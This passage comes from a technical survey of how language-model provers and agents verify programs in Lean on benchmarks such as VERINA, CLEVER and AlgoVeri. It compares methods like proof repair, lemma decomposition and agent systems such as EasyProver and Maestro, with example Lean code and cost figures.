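The method had one such problem, which is more than expected under independence, whereas mismatch would produce fewer. Across all six methods, the expected total is 0.40 and the observed total is 5. However, all five successes are on problem 53, so they amount to a single observation that one very easy problem was easy at both stages.

The counts could not have supported the claim anyway. Even if success at one stage were unrelated to success at the other, Claude 3.7 with COPRA would have had an 83 percent chance of solving no problem at both stages, so a score of zero would not have been surprising. Mismatch between the stages could not explain much of the low score either. The method had 2 certified specifications, so a perfect match would have raised its end-to-end score only from 1 to 2.

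The 2026 runs by Sosso and colleagues allow a larger test. In the runs they compare, their Claude agent certified 62 specifications and 104 implementations, and succeeded at both on 55 problems. If success at one stage were independent of success at the other, about 40 would be expected. Some of the excess probably comes from faulty reference specifications, which can block both stages. On the 78 problems that the audit considered sound, the agent again succeeded at both on 55, close to the expected 54 or so. The high success rates on these problems leave little room for a mismatch between the problems solved at each stage, but neither comparison shows any sign of one.

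### Gains that the end-to-end score misses

Switching Claude 3.7 from the few-shot method to COPRA raised its certified implementations from 3 to 14, but its end-to-end score stayed at 1. The same switch raised GPT-4o's certified implementations from 1 to 6. Each model's share of working programs was the same with both methods, so the gain came from finding more proofs. The end-to-end score reflected almost none of this improvement.

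The stage scores also separate skills that do not always go together. o4-mini wrote the most programs that compiled and passed the sample tests, but proved only 3 of them correct. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fewest and proved 9. Each model solved one problem end to end, but a developer who wanted working Lean code would have had good reason to prefer o4-mini, and one who already had code to verify might have preferred DeepSeek-R1.

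COPRA helped less with the specification stage, where Claude 3.7 went from 1 certified specification to 2 and GPT-4o from 1 to 3. Thakur and colleagues suggest that equivalence proofs are too long to find within the time limit. The times are consistent with this. With Claude, COPRA took an average of 309 seconds, about half the budget, for the two successful equivalence proofs and 166 seconds for the 14 correctness proofs. But these times cover only successful proofs, so they don't show whether the failed attempts needed more time or had a specification that was not equivalent to the reference.

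The CLEVER results don't establish that building a proof tactic by tactic is the best approach either. On VERINA's separate proof task, Ye and colleagues compared COPRA with repeatedly revising whole proofs, using o4-mini for both. With a limit of 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, revision solved 17 of the 189 problems and COPRA solved 9. With 350,000 tokens, revision solved 27 and COPRA solved 15. Revision also used fewer tokens per successful proof, about 58,000 compared with 84,000 for COPRA.

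## Why provers trained on competition mathematics did poorly on programs

By 2025 some language models could prove most of the problems in a standard Lean test of competition mathematics. The same models proved only a small share of the theorems in VERINA and CLEVER, although most of the programs are short. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which can be tested against experiments from 2025 and 2026.

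### How large the gap was

The standard test is miniF2F, a set of formal statements of problems from school competitions and mathematical olympiads. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover both score highly on it (Lin, Tang and colleagues, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025; Wang, Unsal and colleagues, *Kimina-Prover Preview*, 2025). Both are whole-proof models, trained to write a complete Lean proof in one output. Ye and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on VERINA, and Sosso and colleagues tested Kimina-Prover on VERINA and CLEVER before their main audit.

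| Prover | miniF2F | Program proofs, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 88.1% in 32 attempts | VERINA: 11.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 52.9% in one attempt, 80.7% in 8,192 | VERINA: 18.6% (34 of 183); CLEVER: 21.9% (7 of 32) |

Only Kimina has a single-attempt miniF2F score here, and its success rate on VERINA was about a third of that score. On CLEVER, it proved 7 of the 32 theorems, but this result is weaker than it looks because 4 of those 7 were among the 5 worked examples that come with the benchmark. It proved only 3 of the other 27.

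The table exaggerates Goedel-Prover-V2's gap, since the model had 32 attempts at each competition problem and one at each program. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison, because it reports results for four specialised provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina, with 128 attempts at each of 427 theorems from VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri (a set of classical algorithms). The best of the four, BFS-Prover-V2, proved 23.8 percent, so Goedel-Prover-V2 proved less than a quarter even with four times as many attempts as it had on miniF2F. Raising the limit to 1,024 attempts brought little further gain.

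Differences between Lean versions may account for part of the gap. Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a prover that learned an older version may use lemma names that no longer exist. Sosso and colleagues do not state which version they used for Kimina, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Kimina proved only one more VERINA theorem than Lean's `grind` tactic did without a language model. But training on mathematics did not make provers worse at programs than other models of the time, since Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 11.2 percent and o3 scored 4.9 percent.

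The specialised models had lost some flexibility, though. When Ye and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 and the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B the prompts used for the general models, both scored zero because their answers did not follow the required format. The published results use each prover's own prompt template.

### What program proofs require

A competition problem often comes down to one good idea. To prove that 2ab is at most a² + b² for real numbers, it is enough to notice that (a − b)² is never negative:

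```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith`, which handles polynomial inequalities, does the rest of the algebra. A proof about a program usually has to follow the program's branches and recursive calls instead, as the proof of `ins_length` did by induction and a case split. A function with five independent conditions can have 32 cases, and the proof fails if it misses one.

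Programs also bring their own definitions. Li and colleagues call this "concept proliferation". Mathematicians have spent years proving lemmas about real numbers and groups for Mathlib, whereas nobody has proved anything about a helper function that appears in a single program. Their example is `FindSingleNumber`, the VERINA problem of finding the one number in a list that does not appear twice. Its specification uses a helper that collects the copies of a number. In simplified form:

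```lean
def filterlist (x : Int) (nums : List Int) : List Int :=
  nums.filter (fun y => y == x)

theorem length_filterlist (x : Int) (nums : List Int) :
    (filterlist x nums).length = nums.count x := by
  rw [filterlist, List.count_eq_length_filter]
```

The theorem above connects `filterlist` to `count`, and Lean's library has many lemmas about `count`. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that a prover has to establish all the necessary properties of `filterlist` from scratch. But the prover does have to recognise a familiar function under an unfamiliar name and prove that the two agree before it can use the library. In the full version, this proof takes an induction because the helper is recursive.

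Many proofs depend on an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step of a computation. This function adds up a list by carrying a running total:

```lean
def sumFrom (acc : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => acc
  | x :: xs => sumFrom (acc + x) xs

theorem sumFrom_eq (acc : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    sumFrom acc xs = acc + xs.sum := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [sumFrom]
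  | cons x xs ih => simp [sumFrom, ih, Nat.add_assoc]
```

A specification would only require that `sumFrom 0 xs` equal the sum of `xs`. Direct induction on that statement gets stuck, as with the `zip` theorem, because the induction hypothesis covers only a total of 0. The invariant, `sumFrom_eq`, covers every total. It appears in neither the program nor the specification, so the prover has to invent it.

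The useful tactics differ too. According to Li and colleagues, mathematical proofs rely heavily on tactics such as `linarith`, which suits inequalities over the real numbers, while program proofs need tactics for whole numbers, lists and other discrete data. The midpoint in a binary search is a simple case:

```lean
example (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo < hi) : (lo + hi) / 2 < hi := by
  omega
```

Unlike `linarith`, `omega` has rules for the rounding in natural-number division. Competition problems in number theory also involve whole numbers, so the contrast between competition proofs and program proofs is not absolute. Li and colleagues give examples but do not count how often each tactic occurs in the two kinds of proof.

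Ye and colleagues counted errors in failed VERINA proofs, but only for four general-purpose models. Identifiers, tactics and constants that Lean did not recognise accounted for between 13 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 36 percent (o4-mini) of failures. Unfamiliarity with Lean and its library was therefore a common problem even for models without special training in mathematics.

Li and colleagues put most weight on how a prover divides a large theorem into lemmas. For mathematics, models can learn this from textbooks and competition solutions, which explain in ordinary language what to prove first. Li and colleagues say that virtually no such text exists for programs. That is too strong, because algorithm textbooks do contain correctness arguments, but few texts explain how to prove the properties of a particular helper function. Without such guidance, a model may propose lemmas that are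 false. Suppose it wants to prove that `isort`, the insertion sort built from `ins`, returns a sorted list:

```lean
theorem ins_sorted (n : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (ins n xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by sorry

theorem isort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (isort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  cases xs with
  | nil => simp [isort]
  | cons x xs => exact ins_sorted x (isort xs)
```

The second proof follows from the lemma without induction, but the lemma is false, because inserting 2 into `[3, 1]` gives `[2, 3, 1]`, which is not sorted. The correct lemma assumes that `xs` is already sorted. A prover that accepts the false version will use the rest of its budget trying to prove it.

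### How Goedel-Code-Prover divides a theorem

Li and colleagues built a prover around this problem of choosing lemmas. Goedel-Code-Prover uses one language model with 8 billion parameters both to divide theorems and to prove the pieces. It works as follows:

1. The system picks the unproved statement with the most operators. These include logical symbols such as "and" and "for all", and program operations such as addition or taking a list's length.
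2. The model writes several lemmas without proofs, together with a proof of the original statement that uses every one of them. Lean checks this proof.
3. A tool called quickcheck, based on Plausible, tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. One counterexample is enough to reject the whole split.
4. If the split passes both checks, the lemmas replace the original statement. The system repeats these steps for up to 128 rounds, or until another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open.
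5. The model then writes a proof for each remaining lemma and revises it in response to Lean's error messages, again for up to 128 rounds.

In the example above, Lean would accept the proof of `isort_sorted` that uses the false lemma, but quickcheck would probably find a counterexample to the lemma after trying a few inputs.

A split can pass both checks without making the problem easier, for instance if one lemma merely restates the theorem. Li and colleagues therefore give each split a score. Let d(G) be the number of operators in the original statement G, and d₁ to dₖ the numbers in its k lemmas. The score combines the lemma sizes into one figure, D:

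D = T · log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(dₖ/T))

S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

If the split fails either check, S is 0. D is a smoothed version of the largest lemma size, and T controls the smoothing. For k lemmas of the same size d, D equals d + T · log k, so a split into more lemmas of the same size scores lower.

The theorem about `FindSingleNumber` has 18 operators. Li and colleagues split it into one lemma with 7 operators, about the number that appears once, and another with 8, about the numbers that appear twice. With T set to 1 for illustration, D is about 8.3 and S is 1 − 8.3/18, or 0.54. But the complete proof has six lemmas and over 130 lines, including the link between `filterlist` and `count` and an invariant for the recursive search.

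Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Li and colleagues tested the score on theorems that people had divided into lemmas. It was positive for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness and for none of 10 theorems in pure mathematics. This suggests that useful lemmas are shorter than the theorem they support more often in program verification than in pure mathematics. Five sensible splits of program theorems would still have received no credit.

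GPT-5.2 translated about 5,000 programming problems into Lean, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used them to produce 281,000 examples of splitting a theorem and 151,000 of proving a lemma. Li and colleagues trained the model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with S as the reward for splits. For proofs of lemmas, they kept training on successful examples, because a reward that only distinguishes success from failure gives the model little to learn from. They added new lemmas to the pool of training problems.

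| Benchmark | Proved | Average lemmas per proof | Average lines per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189) | 68.8% | 17 | 167 |
| CLEVER (161) | 54.0% | 12 | 138 |
| AlgoVeri (77) | 62.3% | 8 | 130 |

The CLEVER figure covers only correctness proofs. GPT-5.2 wrote the implementations and people checked them, but the system still refuted the correctness theorem for 10 of the 161 problems. In those cases either the code or the reference specification was wrong. The system also refuted 23 VERINA theorems, whereas Sosso and colleagues' provers had found only six faulty entries, perhaps because the two groups used different releases of the benchmark. The table counts the refuted theorems as failures, so it understates the success rate on the true theorems.

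These results required a lot of computing. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes, and the 68.8 percent on VERINA includes every theorem proved in at least one of 32 separate runs. A single run proved 29.1 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system and the earlier provers were not given equal amounts of computing.

The rejected splits are some evidence that finding lemmas is hard. Even after the model was trained, Lean rejected between 45 and 59 percent of its proposed splits because the lemmas did not yield the original theorem. In 32 to 46 percent of runs, quickcheck refuted at least one lemma. But Li and colleagues do not report these rates for mathematics, so the figures do not show that finding lemmas is harder for programs than for mathematics.

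### Repairing proofs with Lean's error messages

Ye and colleagues tested a much simpler method, in which models revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. They gave Goedel-Prover-V2, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B and four general-purpose models up to 64 rounds of revision on each VERINA theorem. For comparison, the same models made up to 64 independent attempts without feedback.

Repair worked better than the same number of independent attempts for both kinds of model. The highest success rate was 20.1 percent, or 38 of the 189 theorems. o4-mini went from 9 theorems on its first attempt to 29 after repair. The two methods differed only in feedback, so repair's advantage over independent attempts is good evidence that some failures in 2025 came from having to write a whole proof without seeing where it went wrong.

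In one of its repaired proofs, o4-mini had to show that a recursive function that removes every copy of a number from a list agrees with the library function `filter`. The first attempt used induction and `simp` but no case split. By the 23rd attempt, the model had moved the argument into a helper lemma, and Lean's error message showed a goal with an unresolved `if`, which pointed directly to the missing step. The next attempt added `by_cases`, and the proof succeeded.

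Repair helped much less on harder problems. o4-mini's success rate rose from 7.4 to 22.2 percent on the theorems from Dafny collections, but only from 1.2 to 6.2 percent on those from students' coursework. After 64 rounds of repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash's successful proofs averaged more than 1,200 characters, compared with 170 for human-written proofs of 46 of the problems. Ye and colleagues found that the models often missed a suitable library lemma and proved the same fact by hand. A model can learn from an error message that a lemma name is wrong, but the message does not necessarily help it find the right one.

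### Training data, model strength and feedback

In preliminary experiments, Sosso and colleagues compared Kimina with systems that could use Lean while they worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.5 with tools for reading Lean's errors and searching its libraries. Numina-Lean-Agent is built on Claude Code and adds a search by meaning, a tool that writes informal proofs, and another model the agent can discuss its approach with. Harmonic's Aristotle searches over partial proofs and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The provers received the reference code and specification but no English description. The counts below leave out entries with known errors.

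| Prover | VERINA, Dafny problems (106) | VERINA, student problems (77) | VERINA, all (183) | CLEVER (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 102 | 57 | 159 | 32 |
| Claude Code | 96 | 40 | 136 | 31 |
| Aristotle | 89 | 43 | 132 | 28 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 31 | 3 | 34 | 7 |
| `grind` | 31 | 2 | 33 | 5 |

Kimina and the Claude-based agents were tested under different conditions, so the table does not prove that training on competition mathematics fails to transfer to programs. Kimina wrote one proof per theorem without feedback, while the agents had three attempts, could revise their work within each, and used a different and probably much stronger model. Sosso and colleagues attribute the agents' success largely to feedback from Lean, and say that whole-proof models might do substantially better if they could revise their proofs too.

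Aristotle is best known for solving olympiad problems, yet it proved 72 percent of the VERINA theorems, which suggests that expertise in mathematics is useful for programs too. Training data could still matter, because Harmonic may also have trained Aristotle on programs.

Other experiments better show how much the method matters. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write whole proofs without feedback, with 128 attempts per theorem. No model they tested this way, including Opus 4.6, proved more than 23.8 percent of the three benchmarks combined. Claude Code, with the older Opus 4.5 and three attempts, proved 74 percent of the sound VERINA entries. The problem sets differ, but Claude Code used the older model, so its access to Lean and Lean's libraries probably explains most of the difference.

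Dividing the theorem also helps when the model stays the same. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B proved 20.1 percent of VERINA when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9 percent with Li and colleagues' procedure. This gain reflects both the smaller lemmas and Lean's feedback, which the model did not receive when it wrote whole proofs.

To measure the effect of training on program proofs, Li and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and changed the models:

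| Model that divides the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole proof) | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

The procedure with two general-purpose models added about 35 percentage points to Gemini's whole-proof score. Replacing both with the specially trained model added another 14. The change of method therefore helped more than training on the right kind of proof, though that training was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform much larger ones. Reinforcement learning contributed only 1 to 3 points, and that gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues had the resources for just one training run.

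*LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) gives stronger evidence, from mathematics, that unfamiliar definitions are a problem for specialised provers. Srinivasan and Patawar wrote 90 theorems about words, represented as lists of symbols, and properties such as having a border (a shorter word that appears at both the beginning and the end). Mathlib has no definitions or lemmas for this field, so a prover faces new concepts much as it does in a program. The specialised provers proved between 1.1 and 8.9 percent of the theorems, while a general-purpose model without extra tools proved 58.9 percent. The study's own system, which supplies the relevant definitions and lets the model consult Lean, proved 96.7 percent.

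Srinivasan and Patawar conclude that specialised provers fail mainly because the subject lies outside their training data, not because the reasoning is inherently difficult. The general model's result supports the claim that the reasoning is not inherently difficult, but that model may also have been stronger overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training data.

The most direct test would be to give Kimina the same tools and number of attempts as Claude Code, but nobody in these studies did that. Ye and colleagues' repair experiment comes closest, because Goedel-Prover-V2 received Lean's errors for up to 64 rounds. The highest success rate for any model in that experiment was 20.1 percent, so Goedel-Prover-V2 did no better than that. Error messages alone were not enough to bring a competition-trained prover near the agents' results. The agents' remaining advantage could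 come from stronger models, from library search and other tools, or from broader training. The comparisons do not separate these explanations.

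## How proving agents raised the scores in 2026

By October 2026, several proving agents could settle every theorem in VERINA. A proving agent is a language model that works in a loop with Lean, reading errors, searching libraries and revising its proof. Earlier comparisons did not show how much of the agents' advantage came from stronger models and how much from the systems around them. Later experiments help to separate the two by running the same models both as ordinary coding agents and inside more elaborate provers.

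### How an agent works through the removeElement problem

`removeElement` is one of VERINA's easier problems, but it illustrates the main steps. The agent receives the code, `s.eraseIdx! k`, and has to prove the three clauses of the postcondition. It could proceed as follows.

The agent first unfolds the definitions and reads the goal. Lean shows the assumption, `k < s.size`, and the first clause to prove, `(s.eraseIdx! k).size = s.size - 1`.

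It then searches the library for facts about deletion. Lean has lemmas about `eraseIdx`, which requires a proof that the index is in range. VERINA's code uses `eraseIdx!`, which requires no proof and checks the index when the program runs. The agent splits off a helper lemma to connect the two:

```lean
theorem erase_eq (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (h : k < s.size) :
    s.eraseIdx! k = s.eraseIdx k h := by
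  simp [Array.eraseIdx!, h]
```

With this lemma available, the agent tries tactics such as `simp`, `omega` and `grind` on each clause. The first clause needs only `simp`, because the library already has a lemma about the size of the result.

The third clause takes some repair. It states that from position `k` onwards, entry `i` of the result is `s[i + 1]!`. The library lemma uses the notation `s[i + 1]`, which requires a proof that the position exists, while the specification uses `s[i + 1]!`, which returns a default value if it does not. The agent's first attempt to apply the lemma fails, and the error message shows that Lean needs a proof of `i + 1 < s.size`. The result has `s.size - 1` entries and `i` is one of its positions, so the missing fact is simple arithmetic:

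```lean
example (i n : Nat) (h : i < n - 1) : i + 1 < n := by omega
```

If every attempt to prove a goal fails, the agent can try to prove the goal's negation. For instance, if the precondition wrongly allowed `k` to equal the array's length, the array `#[7]` with `k` equal to 1 would refute the theorem, and the agent could stop looking for a proof.

Some systems divide these jobs among specialists. In CoCo-Prover, Yao and colleagues use four: an automatic search without a language model, a proof writer, a planner that proposes helper lemmas, and a reviewer that looks for counterexamples and decides how far to backtrack. A language model acts as a router. It chooses a specialist for each group of goals and sets how much reasoning that specialist may use.

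### EasyProver's recursive search

EasyProver, from Amazon Web Services, lets agents create other agents. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) run it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and no additional training.

A parent agent can launch child agents to prove a lemma or try a different strategy. Each child starts with an empty context and its own copy of the project. It has the same tools as its parent, so it can launch children too. It returns a proof, a counterexample or a partial result, which the parent reads at its next turn without waiting for the other children.

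This arrangement keeps failed work out of the parent's context. A child may need dozens of attempts to prove a lemma, but the parent receives only the lemma. A tool for testing tactics in parallel does the same on a smaller scale. In one example, it returned a successful tactic of about 30 tokens and discarded about 30,000 tokens of test output.

The hardest proofs used more than 300 child agents, with at most 64 active at a time. That many agents would overload a single Lean installation, so EasyProver sends their requests to a pool of servers with Mathlib already loaded. Loading Mathlib takes tens of seconds, but a server can then check a piece of Lean code in about 0.2 seconds. The search ends when a proof passes a final check by `comparator`.

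| Benchmark | EasyProver's result |
|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 of 189 proved or refuted |
| CLEVER | 113 of 143 proved or refuted |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 proved or refuted |
| NTP4VC, theorems from existing verification projects | 588 proved and 9 refuted, of 600 |
| PutnamBench, problems from a university mathematics competition | 669 of 672 proved |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 6 of 6 proved |

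Ganguly and colleagues did not test how much each component contributes, or how Fable 5 performs with Lean but without EasyProver. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) tested the latter in *MAESTRO*, running Fable 5 in Claude Code with ordinary Lean tools and also in their own system, Maestro.

| Fable 5 used in | PutnamBench (672) | NTP4VC (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 661 proved | 589 proved |
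| EasyProver | 669 proved | 588 proved, 9 refuted |
| Maestro | 668 proved, 2 refuted | 588 proved, 11 refuted |

The plain agent came within eight problems of EasyProver on PutnamBench and proved one more theorem than EasyProver on NTP4VC, though the settings differ somewhat. The model and ordinary Lean tools therefore account for most of EasyProver's score on these benchmarks. EasyProver's recursive search may matter more on harder theorems.

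CoCo-Prover helps weaker models more. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an ordinary coding agent proved 110 of the 189 VERINA theorems, while CoCo-Prover proved all 189.

### Proofs, refutations and the source of the code

Ganguly and colleagues count a task as resolved if Lean accepts a proof of the theorem or its negation. This is a fair measure of a prover, but proving the negation does not produce a verified program.

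Harmonic reports that Aristotle resolved 183 VERINA tasks, 160 of them with proofs, which implies that it refuted the other 23. Goedel-Code-Prover also refuted 23 VERINA theorems, whereas Yao and colleagues report that CoCo-Prover proved all 189. A theorem refuted in Lean cannot also have a valid proof, so CoCo-Prover must have worked on different statements or code, probably from a corrected release. EasyProver's 189 may therefore include about 23 refutations or none, depending on which release it used.

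Logical Intelligence claims that its prover, Aleph, scores 100 percent on VERINA. Ganguly and colleagues list this as a "reported score", but label other entries as proved or resolved.

Refutations often expose mistakes in the formal statement. One PutnamBench problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is an infinite series. The formal version contains `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, so the formal statement becomes "0 is irrational", which is false. Maestro refuted this statement and one other in the benchmark. If EasyProver used the same version of PutnamBench, only 670 of the 672 statements were provable, and it proved all but one of them.

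EasyProver writes only the proof. Each task fixes everything before it, including the program and the theorem statement. VERINA comes with reference code, but CLEVER and AlgoVeri do not, so their programs must be written first. For CoCo-Prover's tests, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them, and Yao and colleagues checked them by hand and gave every prover the same code. Scores on these benchmarks depend partly on how easy that code is to reason about.

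EasyProver resolved 79 percent of the 143 CLEVER tasks that translate to its version of Lean, or 70 percent of all 161 if the other 18 count as failures. CoCo-Prover's score is 161 out of 161, but Sosso and colleagues found four CLEVER entries that are infeasible as published, two of them because they depend on unsolved mathematical conjectures. CoCo-Prover is unlikely to have settled those conjectures, so its theorems for these entries probably differed from the published ones.

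### What remains of the gap with mathematics

In 2025, provers that solved more than 80 percent of miniF2F proved less than a quarter of the program theorems. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, did better on programs than on mathematics. Running in plain Claude Code in the Maestro experiments, it solved all 189 VERINA problems and wrote the code itself. It proved 587 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (87 percent) and one of the six olympiad problems of 2026.

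VERINA's functions are short, while a Putnam problem can be difficult even for a strong mathematics student, so the scores do not show that programs are easier to verify than mathematics is to prove. The stronger systems are also so close to the maximum on both benchmarks that a gap in either direction would no longer be visible in the scores.

Agents still often fail tasks in both fields. The June 2026 release of arXivLean contains 48 theorems from recent research papers. Plain coding agents proved between 11 and 25 of them, and Maestro proved between 20 and 34. Given 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample from AEGIS, a set of theorems about Rust programs translated into Lean. The two sets are too different to show which subject is harder.

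### Planning the code and the proof together

Provers such as EasyProver have to accept whatever program they receive. An agent that writes the code as well can choose a program that is easier to verify. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, built a system around this choice. (The first two authors also led the work on Goedel-Code-Prover.) Their example is a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list, which a programmer might write in either of these ways:

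```lean
def listMaxA : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | [x] => x
  | x :: y :: t => max x (listMaxA (y :: t))

def listMaxB : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | x :: t => t.foldl max x
```

Both functions give the same answers. The value for the empty list does not matter because the precondition excludes it. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. An induction for `listMaxA` can follow the function's own cases, and the induction hypothesis applies directly to the rest of the list.

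The second function is shorter and uses `foldl`, which goes through the list while keeping the largest value found so far. Its proof needs a lemma that covers every starting value, as the proof about `sumFrom` did. An agent that writes `listMaxB` first may fail several proofs before discovering that it needs this lemma.

P³ therefore makes the agent write a plan before any code. The plan specifies:

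- the formal requirements and any instruction about the algorithm;
- the structure of the program, including its recursion and data;
- the library functions and lemmas the agent expects to use;
- the invariant, the structure of the proof and the helper lemmas.

The agent compares several plans and chooses the one that seems to need the least proof work. It fixes small errors without changing the plan, but returns to planning if the proof needs a different algorithm, invariant or major lemma.

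Making the proof easy can also lead to a bad program. For instance, a search that checks every element is easier to verify than binary search but much slower on a long sorted array. Li and colleagues therefore gave each VERINA task an extra instruction stating the expected algorithm or running time, and counted only solutions that followed it. Each attempt was limited to $30 and 180 minutes.

| Model | Plain agent | Code first, then proof | P³ |
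|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.3% | 60.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0% | 61.9% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% | 68.3% | 74.6% |

P³ gave the best result with every model. Li and colleagues also tested a version with Opus 4.7 that planned the code but was barred from planning the proof, to find out whether any kind of planning would help as much. It solved 69.8 percent of VERINA, compared with 74.6 percent for P³. The difference is nine problems in a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On AlgoVeri, P³ scored 48.1 percent and the other version scored 44.8 percent.

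Opus 4.7 failed on 48 VERINA tasks. Li and colleagues attribute only four of those failures to an inadequate plan, so better plans could not have prevented many of them.

Joint planning saved the most effort on hard tasks. On the most expensive quarter of each benchmark, it reduced cost by up to 40 percent relative to the cheaper alternative. One AlgoVeri task asks for deletion from a red-black tree, a search tree that must stay balanced. The code-first agent wrote 6,344 lines on one approach without finishing, then succeeded with another in 1,176 lines. P³ compared the two approaches before starting and finished in 1,105 lines. Most of the saving came from avoiding the failed approach.

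### Repairing the code when a proof fails

Maestro handles the same problem later in the process, by letting a failed proof change the code. A coordinator oversees the project and assigns other agents to write proofs, divide theorems into lemmas or look for a different approach. When a prover fails, it reports what it tried and whether the problem is a missing lemma, a false statement or the overall plan. If the plan behind a branch of the proof was wrong, the coordinator can remove the whole branch, including lemmas already proved.

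The specification stays fixed. If an agent reports that a theorem is false, Maestro requires a proof of the negation or a counterexample that Lean accepts. If the theorem is about a program, the coordinator sends the counterexample to the agent that wrote the code and keeps the lemmas that still apply to the revised code.

In an AlgoVeri task, two models implemented the standard push-relabel algorithm, which computes the largest possible flow through a network. Their code passed every test that Maestro had generated. During the proof, an agent found that the output violated the specification on a network that listed the same link twice. Claude Opus 5 revised the code, and Maestro proved it correct. Li and colleagues present this as a bug that tests had missed. But they also note that the specification treats repeated links differently from the textbook definition, so the specification may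 have been unusual, rather than the code. Maestro cannot repair a specification, because it treats the specification as correct.

On VERINA, Maestro could not improve the score because each of the four models tested already solved all 189 problems as a plain coding agent, writing both code and proof. On AlgoVeri, plain agents solved 69 to 71 of the 77 problems, and Maestro solved 75 or 76.

These scores are much higher than those of P³, and newer models cannot fully explain the difference. In Maestro, GPT-5.4 solved 188 VERINA problems, whereas the later GPT-5.5 solved about 146 in P³. The required algorithms probably made the P³ tasks harder, but the systems also differ in other ways.

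A further experiment tested whether dividing theorems into lemmas was enough. On FATE-X, a set of 100 problems in abstract algebra, Fable 5 proved 77 as a plain agent and 76 with a system that kept splitting whatever it could not prove. Maestro proved 91. Dividing theorems had helped in the Goedel-Code-Prover experiments, but the models there otherwise wrote whole proofs without feedback. A strong agent can already choose its own lemmas, so a fixed rule for splitting adds little.

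### Imperative programs with loops

Most programs in these benchmarks are recursive functions, while much ordinary software uses loops that update variables. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* presents LeetProof, which writes programs with such loops in Velvet, a verifier built as a Lean library.

The agent writes a loop and its invariants. Velvet turns them into separate theorems, called verification conditions, which together imply that the program is correct. One example program checks whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet generates 15 conditions for it, and automatic tactics prove 14. The remaining one needs the fact that a number above 1 is prime if it has no divisor from 2 up to its square root.

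LeetProof tests each invariant before trying to prove it. It runs the program on random inputs and checks the invariant before the loop and after every iteration. A false invariant usually fails quickly, so the agent doesn't waste time trying to prove it.

With GPT-5.2 and a limit of $5 per problem, LeetProof wrote and fully verified programs for 28 of 50 LeetCode problems, compared with 17 for an agent that wrote ordinary Lean functions. Fifteen of the problems had informed LeetProof's design. On the other 35, LeetProof succeeded on 23 and the other agent on 16. LeetProof left 18 proofs unfinished, and Aristotle completed them all. Aristotle also completed 23 of 30 proofs for the ordinary Lean functions.

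Recursion was sometimes easier to verify than a loop. In one problem, the program must reverse the letters in a string and leave the non-letter characters in place. A recursive function skips those characters naturally, while the loop version moves two indices towards each other and needs a complicated invariant. The agent fully verified only the recursive version.

WybeCoder is another Lean system for imperative programs. Sosso and colleagues point out that its CLEVER results come from an imperative translation of the benchmark, so they cannot be compared with scores on the original.

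### What the proofs cost

Yao and colleagues give the most detailed costs for VERINA, with a limit of $30 per problem. These costs cover only the proofs, since the code and specifications already existed.

| Model | Proved by a plain coding agent | Proved by CoCo-Prover | CoCo-Prover's cost for these proofs | Average per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 165 | 189 | $245.40 | $1.30 |
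| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 186 | $537.40 | $2.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 110 | 189 | $80.30 | $0.42 |

The cost of a proof varied widely between problems. With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost $111.80 to run on the 165 theorems that the plain agent could also prove, or about 68 cents each. The other 24 theorems, about an eighth of the benchmark, cost $133.60, or about $5.57 each, and accounted for more than half the total.

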